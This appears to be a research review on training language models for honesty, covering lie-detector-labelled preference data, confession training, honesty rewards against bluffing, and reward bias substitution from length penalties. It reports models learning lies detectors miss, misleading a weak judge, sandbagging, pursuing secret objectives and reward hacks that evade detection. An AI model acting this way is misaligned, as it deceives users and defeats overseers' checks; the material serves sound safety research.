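Developers can also use a score from activations earlier, when they label the preference data. To study this, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset called DolusChat, described in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. It has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background directly contradicts it.

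The detector is a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on correct labels for 5 per cent of the examples. In the proposed scheme, answers the detector flags go to an expensive labeller who can recognise lies. The rest go to a cheap labeller who can't, and who prefers lies because they sound better. Cundy and Gleave simulated both labellers with fixed rewards and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn those rewards into preferences.

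| Answer | Reward | Chance of beating the truthful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected lie | 2 | 73% |
| Truth | 1 | – |
| Detected lie | −1 | 12% |

(The paper gives 5 per cent for a detected lie, but the formula gives 12 per cent for a gap of 2.)

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector earns 2 − 3t on average. This is less than the reward for truth whenever t is above one-third, so such a policy would usually earn more by telling the truth. But a lie that the detector misses still earns 2, the highest reward available, so some incentive to lie remains unless the detector catches every lie.

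The formula for the optimal policy shows how much this matters. Suppose the starting model lies in 20 per cent of its answers. The table gives the share of the optimal policy's answers that would be undetected lies, for two values of β, the weight of the KL penalty.

| Lies the detector catches | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 6% | 58% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 12% |

A better detector makes undetected lies rarer at the start, and a stronger penalty limits how much training can multiply them.

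### The conditions that produced honest models

Cundy and Gleave's experiments support both parts of that calculation. With a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies, GRPO produced a policy that lied in 8 per cent of its answers. With one that caught about 70 per cent, strengthening the KL penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero. The penalty works here because the reference model is mostly honest. With less accurate detectors, GRPO could produce policies that mostly deceived users without being detected.

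The third condition was less exploration. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so a policy trained with it has fewer chances than one trained with GRPO to find lies that earn the top reward. With detectors of realistic accuracy, DPO kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent. A typical policy lied in 15 per cent of its answers; its detector caught 82 per cent of lies. Changing the KL penalty made little difference to DPO.

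At β = 0.1, the value Cundy and Gleave normally used, the formula predicts that undetected lies should dominate even when the detector catches 90 per cent of lies. Yet their policies were mostly honest with detectors that accurate. They suggest that the reward model's training data contained too few undetected lies for it to learn that such lies score higher. If so, some of the honesty depended on a weakness in the reward model. Consistent with this, training with a more precise reward model needed a more accurate detector to produce honest policies.

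GPT-4o labelled which answers were lies, and its labels agreed with human labels 91 per cent of the time. The 8 per cent rate of lying is only approximate, because GPT-4o's error rate is about as large.

The scheme saves the most when lies are rare. If one answer in twenty is a lie, a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest answers sends about 5 per cent of all answers to the expensive reviewer. Checking the same number at random would find only 5 per cent of the lies. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling examples to train the detector.

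### Larger models and unfamiliar data

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Larger models gave the detector clearer activations, which outweighed any advantage a larger reward model might have had in learning the labels' weaknesses. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies in the preference data, undetected lies made up 34 per cent of answers from the smallest Llama and 14 per cent from the largest.

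Even so, 14 per cent is high for a detector that missed only one lie in a hundred. That miss rate comes from answers already in the dataset (the audit distribution), while the 14 per cent comes from answers the policy itself produced (the policy-induced distribution).

False alarms were a bigger obstacle when the detector's training data didn't match the answers it had to label. With the threshold set to catch 90 per cent of lies, these were the shares of honest answers that the detector wrongly flagged:

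| Detector trained on | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Two other datasets of lies | 3.7% and 14% | 43% to 67% |

Another mismatch arose when the detector learned from other models' text and then labelled the policy's own answers. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama's truthful answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore recommend training the detector on the same kind of text that the policy will train on.

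They also tested a version that skips review and gives every flagged answer a negative reward. It worked about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare. With many false alarms, it would penalise honest answers, whereas the full method would only need more review.

### Rewards for a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

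In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might learn to confess honestly even if the judge is easy to fool. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 10 per cent of the time, and a cheating attempt passes 50 per cent of the time. Cheating then maximises the expected reward for the answer. In the confession, a false denial might also fool the judge 50 per cent of the time, but a model that cheated can show exactly how it did so. If the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than denying.

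OpenAI tested this with a weak judge on writing tasks that set a word count for each sentence. The model learned to mislead the judge about its word counts, so the judge graded the answers less accurately. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all cases, so the share of failures the model didn't confess would be higher. If it had misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have left 11 per cent of its failures unconfessed. OpenAI reports that most failures to confess came from genuine confusion, so confessions are probably least reliable for faults the model doesn't notice.

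Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say so clearly. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out the reason.

A smaller experiment used supervised examples instead of a reward. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model secret objectives and told it not to reveal them. Its admissions under questioning identified which cases had a secret objective with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 before the training. But the model still pursued those objectives about as successfully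 as before.

OpenAI likewise says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Confession training updates the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so it could in theory change those answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training an adapter to do the honest reporting. The adapter is a small set of added weights that stays off while the main model answers.

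### How much an honest answer has to pay

A reward for honesty also has to compete with whatever else the model could earn. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with small models that judged whether a Python function was correct. The verdict "correct" earned a reward b without any check. The verdict "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. On a buggy function, "correct" is therefore a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid input with probability p, honesty pays more on average when

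p × r > b

One model had a p of 0.735, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b. Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty never collapsed in a run that started above this threshold.

Rewards far above the threshold caused the opposite error, as models learned to label too many programs as buggy. When p × r was three times b, two models recognised only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs. When it was twice b, they did about as well as before training.

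Some runs that started just below the threshold recovered, because the model got better at finding evidence and p rose. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a generous reward and cutting it once p is high enough. On the harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67 per cent honest, while training with the lower reward from the start left it at most 47 per cent honest.

The same calculation applies to vague answers. "Battery life depends on many factors" is as safe as an unchecked "correct", because no check will show that it is false. If a vague answer reliably earns b, a policy that often gets the specific figure wrong will do better by staying vague.

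### Contradiction, flattery or belief

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the speaker thinks is most likely, whether or not it is true. Few of the signals test whether an answer is honest in this sense.

- **Hindsight feedback** measures whether the advice led to a good decision, so it usually penalises honest mistakes as well as deception. It comes closer to measuring belief when the assistant's own model simulates the outcome, because the reward then depends on what that model expects.
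- **The sycophancy probe** measures resemblance to examples of flattery and agreement. It doesn't test whether the model thinks the user is right.
- **The DolusChat detector** learns from answers that contradict known facts. It reads activations, but its labels don't record what the model believed.
- **Confessions** come closest to belief, since the judge rewards an account of what the model thinks it did. But the judge can only score how convincing that account is.

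Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, argue that lie detectors need to be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. They found that many models trained for such tests don't meet this condition, which makes earlier results hard to interpret. Bottman and Oblomkov provide some evidence that beliefs can survive dishonest training. After one of their models had learned to bluff, a probe fitted before that training could still recover the right answer from the model's activations.

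Even a perfect lie detector would miss much of what makes an answer unhelpful. Anthropic notes that such a detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. Under the DolusChat rewards, "Battery life depends on many factors" receives a reward of 1 because it contradicts nothing, the same reward as "It lasts six hours". Suppose a model gives the specific answer 50 per cent of the time, the vacuous one 30 per cent and a lie 20 per cent. If training removes the lies and leaves the ratio of the other two unchanged, the vacuous share rises to 37.5 per cent.

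Hindsight feedback can penalise a vacuous answer if it leads the shopper to miss a good purchase, but it doesn't penalise padding that has no effect on the decision. Prasad and colleagues multiply their reward by a score for "substantiveness", but this score only measures whether the output is on topic, so it doesn't penalise a generality about batteries.

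## How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Removing lies can make vacuous answers more common, because the probability of the lies shifts to the remaining answers. Something similar can happen when a developer corrects one bias in a reward but leaves others. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues penalised length while training a small model. Its answers became shorter, but also more overconfident and less accurate. The researchers call this kind of failure reward bias substitution, and prove that tests on a fixed set of responses cannot rule it out.

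### Why the faults are linked

Length, flattery and overconfidence are related, so correcting a reward for one can affect the others. Language models tend to write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and explanations. Fein and colleagues found that reward models often give lower scores to expressions of doubt. A length penalty further encourages the policy to drop its hedges, since every hedge uses tokens.

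Flattery is also linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude. The prompts were Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a dispute, and Reddit users had judged every poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than answers that didn't (95 per cent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the post. In a separate query, the models gave one-word verdicts on who was at fault, and these had no clear association with the length of their answers.

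Agreeing with someone may take fewer words than explaining what they did wrong, so a length penalty could favour agreement. However, the data are observational, and the pattern held in only six of the eight models. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment in which training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias towards either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. Developers therefore can't assume they know whether correcting one bias will weaken or strengthen the other.

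### A training run with a length penalty

To test for substitution directly, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions. The reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 8, a 12-token hedge lowers the score by about one point. The researchers trained each policy for 600 steps, using λ values of 0, 4 and 8 and four random seeds for each value. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five that Fein and colleagues studied.

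They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state its confidence in each answer. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
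| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
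| Correct answers abandoned under pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage at λ = 8. The effects at λ = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly. The link between short answers and endorsement in the Reddit data therefore did not lead to more sycophancy, at least on this measure.

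Most of the increase in overconfidence came from a fall in accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of them. The explanation that optimisation moved from length to confidence is therefore incomplete, and the researchers did not test whether the reward model rewarded the policy for sounding sure. They cite a separate audit which found that this reward model gives higher scores to answers with invented supporting details. Rewarding such details could also lower accuracy.

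Refusals are another possible cause. The researchers did not count them and think an increase unlikely, but the grader would presumably have marked a refusal as wrong. They cite earlier work in which policies trained with a similar penalty became over-cautious and refused too often. The figures at λ = 8 are also slightly inconsistent. Calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the same answers, yet the table gives 0.41 for the error and 0.43 for the gap. Perhaps some answers had no readable confidence and counted only towards accuracy.

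The stable MMLU score suggests that the policy had not lost its general ability. But MMLU is multiple choice, so it may miss problems that appear when the policy has to write its own answer.

The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and nobody seems to have independently replicated it yet. A smaller project, *side effects of length penalty in rl*, penalised the length of two models' reasoning while training them on mathematics. It found some laziness and shortcuts, but the models' reasoning became more faithful on a test whose questions contained hints. The two results are compatible because that penalty applied to mathematical reasoning, where the reward can depend on whether the final answer is correct.

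### A small example with two features

An invented example shows how a correction can strengthen a fault it doesn't touch. Suppose a reward model gives one point to a long answer and one point to a firm answer (one without hedges). The starting model hedges in four out of five long answers and one out of five short ones. With β at 1, the formula for the optimal policy gives these shares:

| Answer | Starting share | Trained on the original reward | Trained without the point for length |
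|---|---|---|---|
| Long and hedged | 40% | 36% | 22% |
| Long and firm | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Short and hedged | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Short and firm | 40% | 36% | 58% |
| **All firm answers** | 50% | 61% | 73% |

The correction reduces the share of long answers from 61 to 37 per cent, as intended. But it also raises the share of firm answers from 61 to 73 per cent, although the reward for firmness is still one point. Firm answers increase because most long answers were hedged, so the original point for length partly offset the point for firmness, and the correction removes that offset.

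The correction's effect on the share of firm answers depends on the starting model. If the model hedged equally often in long and short answers, the share would be 73 per cent with or without the correction. If its long answers were mostly firm, the correction would reduce the share from 83 to 73 per cent.

Suppose the developer audits the corrected reward on a fixed test set with equal numbers of all four kinds of answer. The audit shows that length no longer affects the score. The result is the same for all three starting models, even though the correction makes firm answers more common in one and less common in another, and doesn't change their frequency in the third.

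### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They look at how true quality changed and whether any other irrelevant feature shifted.

| True quality | Other features unchanged | Another feature shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
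| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length-penalty run at λ = 8 counts as harmful substitution if we treat TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for true quality and stated confidence as the feature that shifted.

Their first theorem concerns tests on the audit distribution, the fixed set of responses. It proves that no such test can always distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the starting model. The original reward gives equal weight to the fault being corrected, a second fault and true quality, and the correction removes the first of these. Any other property then changes by

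change in average = −(correlation with the corrected fault in the starting model) / β

With β at 1, and 0.1 as an example of a small positive correlation, the four cases in the proof are:

| Correlation with second fault | Correlation with quality | Change in second fault | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
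| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the second fault becomes less common, which still counts as substitution because the definition includes shifts in either direction. A correction strengthens the second fault only if the correlation is negative, as it was between length and firmness in the invented example. Changing 0.5 to −0.5 in that row would make the second fault more common without affecting the rest of the proof.

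The theorem shows that a good audit score can't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show that audits are useless. In one study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, the benchmark accuracy of ten reward models correlated at 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and at 0.61 with those of PPO. The proof also relies on a test set that doesn't come from the starting model. If it does, a tester who knows β can reweight the responses to estimate what training would produce, though the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely generates.

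According to the second theorem, a tester can identify the outcome by measuring quality and the other features on responses from both trained policies. This is almost true by definition, because these measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it specifies what a developer has to measure.

The proofs need several assumptions:

- Each policy is the exact optimum for its reward and KL penalty, in conversations of a single turn.
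- The rewards and features have finite limits on the starting model's responses.
- No feature duplicates another or is a fixed combination of others.
- Each feature can change while the others stay the same. This fails for some counts, since a very short answer has little room for exclamation marks.
- For the second theorem, the tester also knows the true quality and which features are irrelevant to it.

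The last assumption is the hardest to meet. Length is partly irrelevant and partly a sign of useful content, but the theory allows only one or the other. The theory also covers only averages, so it would not detect a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones.

### Two length corrections under selection

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two of the length corrections described earlier, Huang and colleagues' regression and Fein and colleagues' removal of a verbosity direction. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and a reward model chose the best. The table covers 512 general prompts from AlpacaEval. It shows the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt, and length-adjusted win rates for answers chosen after the correction against those chosen before it.

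| Reward model | Correlation before | After regression | After direction removal | Win rate, regression | Win rate, direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
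| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression had worked well across pooled prompts, but within prompts it strengthened the correlation for three of the four newer reward models. On the maths problems in GSM8K, its errors were in the opposite direction, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on these problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

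Even the correlation within prompts predicted quality poorly. Removing the direction brought AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation close to zero, yet that combination had the lowest win rate in the table. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation after the regression, but its choices improved slightly. The researchers did not measure confidence or flattery in the chosen answers, so they can't say whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

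Fein and Lamparth helped develop the direction-removal method, so this isn't an independent comparison. The researchers also ran the regression only at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger setting worked best on RewardBench.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published methods for correcting preference training, looking for evidence of clean success.

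| Evidence | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose after selection or training, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolates the correction's effect on quality after selection or training | 13 |

None of the 30 reported enough to rule out substitution, and none measured confidence in the corrected policy's outputs. The methods may still have worked. The two corrections that the researchers retested are among the five in the first row, and both improved results for some reward models. *ODIN*, which splits the reward into a quality score and a length score, is in the second row. Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy probe is in the third because they did not measure the quality of the answers it selected.

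*BiasReducer*, which is not among the 30, comes closer to the standard. Liu and colleagues tested their edited reward model with both best-of-n sampling and GRPO, and both sycophancy and padding fell. But their ratings did not cover confidence, which shifted in the length-penalty experiment.

### Testing a vacuity classifier before using it as a reward

A classifier for vacuous text carries the same risk even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose a model answers hard questions correctly 10 per cent of the time, wrongly 30 per cent and vacuously 60 per cent. A penalty that eliminates the vacuous answers and treats the others equally raises the share of correct answers from 10 to 25 per cent, but it also raises the share of wrong answers from 30 to 75 per cent.

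Lamparth and colleagues recommend checks for any correction to a reward. Adapted to a vacuity classifier, and combined with fresh human labels, they give the following procedure:

1. **List what else could change.** Before training, choose a measure of quality and a set of other features to track. Length, stated confidence and sycophancy are the minimum that the researchers suggest. For a vacuity classifier, invented details, filler claims, refusals and justified hedges also belong on the list. Include questions that the model can't answer.
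2. **Run best-of-n sampling with and without the classifier.** Use the same prompts and sampled answers for both, and increase n from 4 to 16 to 64. A fault that grows with n is likely to grow in training too. Measure correlations within prompts, not across them.
3. **Train short runs at several penalty weights.** Include a weight of zero, which separates the effect of the penalty from that of training, and use several seeds. If quality falls at full weight but rises at a lower one, the penalty was too strong. If it falls at every weight, the classifier is probably penalising something useful.
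4. **Repeat with a second starting model from a different family.** The first theorem's four outcomes came from changing only the starting model. If possible, also fit the classifier once to human labels and once to labels from an LLM judge, because the source of the labels can change the outcome.
5. **Collect new human labels on the trained policies' answers.** Raters should see the question and the relevant facts but not know which policy wrote each answer. Narrow questions, such as "Does this give the figure the user asked for?", should produce better agreement than asking whether a text is slop. Any LLM judge used alongside them should not share the rubric behind the reward.
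6. **Compare the classifier with the new labels.** Suppose it flagged 27 per cent of answers before training and flags 2 per cent afterwards, while raters find that 12 per cent are still vacuous. If its flags are correct, it now catches only a sixth of the vacuous answers, and most of the apparent improvement since its last audit needs rechecking.

Sample size limits what these comparisons can detect. With 400 labelled answers from each policy and about 20 per cent of them vacuous, the margin of error on the difference is about 5.5 percentage points. Tracking many features also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to shift when nothing has changed. If eight independent features each have a 5 per cent chance of such a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur about a third of the time. Lamparth and colleagues accept extra false alarms to miss fewer real shifts.

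The developer should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling β. (GRPO largely avoids this by dividing by the spread within each group.)

Passing every check shows only that the measured features did not shift, so monitoring has to continue during training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising the reward hacks that a detector caught led policies to hack in ways it couldn't detect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes Dynalize, a system that looks for new kinds of reward hacking during training and penalises them. In counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better responses than the reward model alone.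 Retraining the reward model on the same discovered behaviours did not prevent hacking, and its accuracy on a fixed test set rose only from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent. Dynalize can respond to a new form of hacking only after the policy has started to use it.
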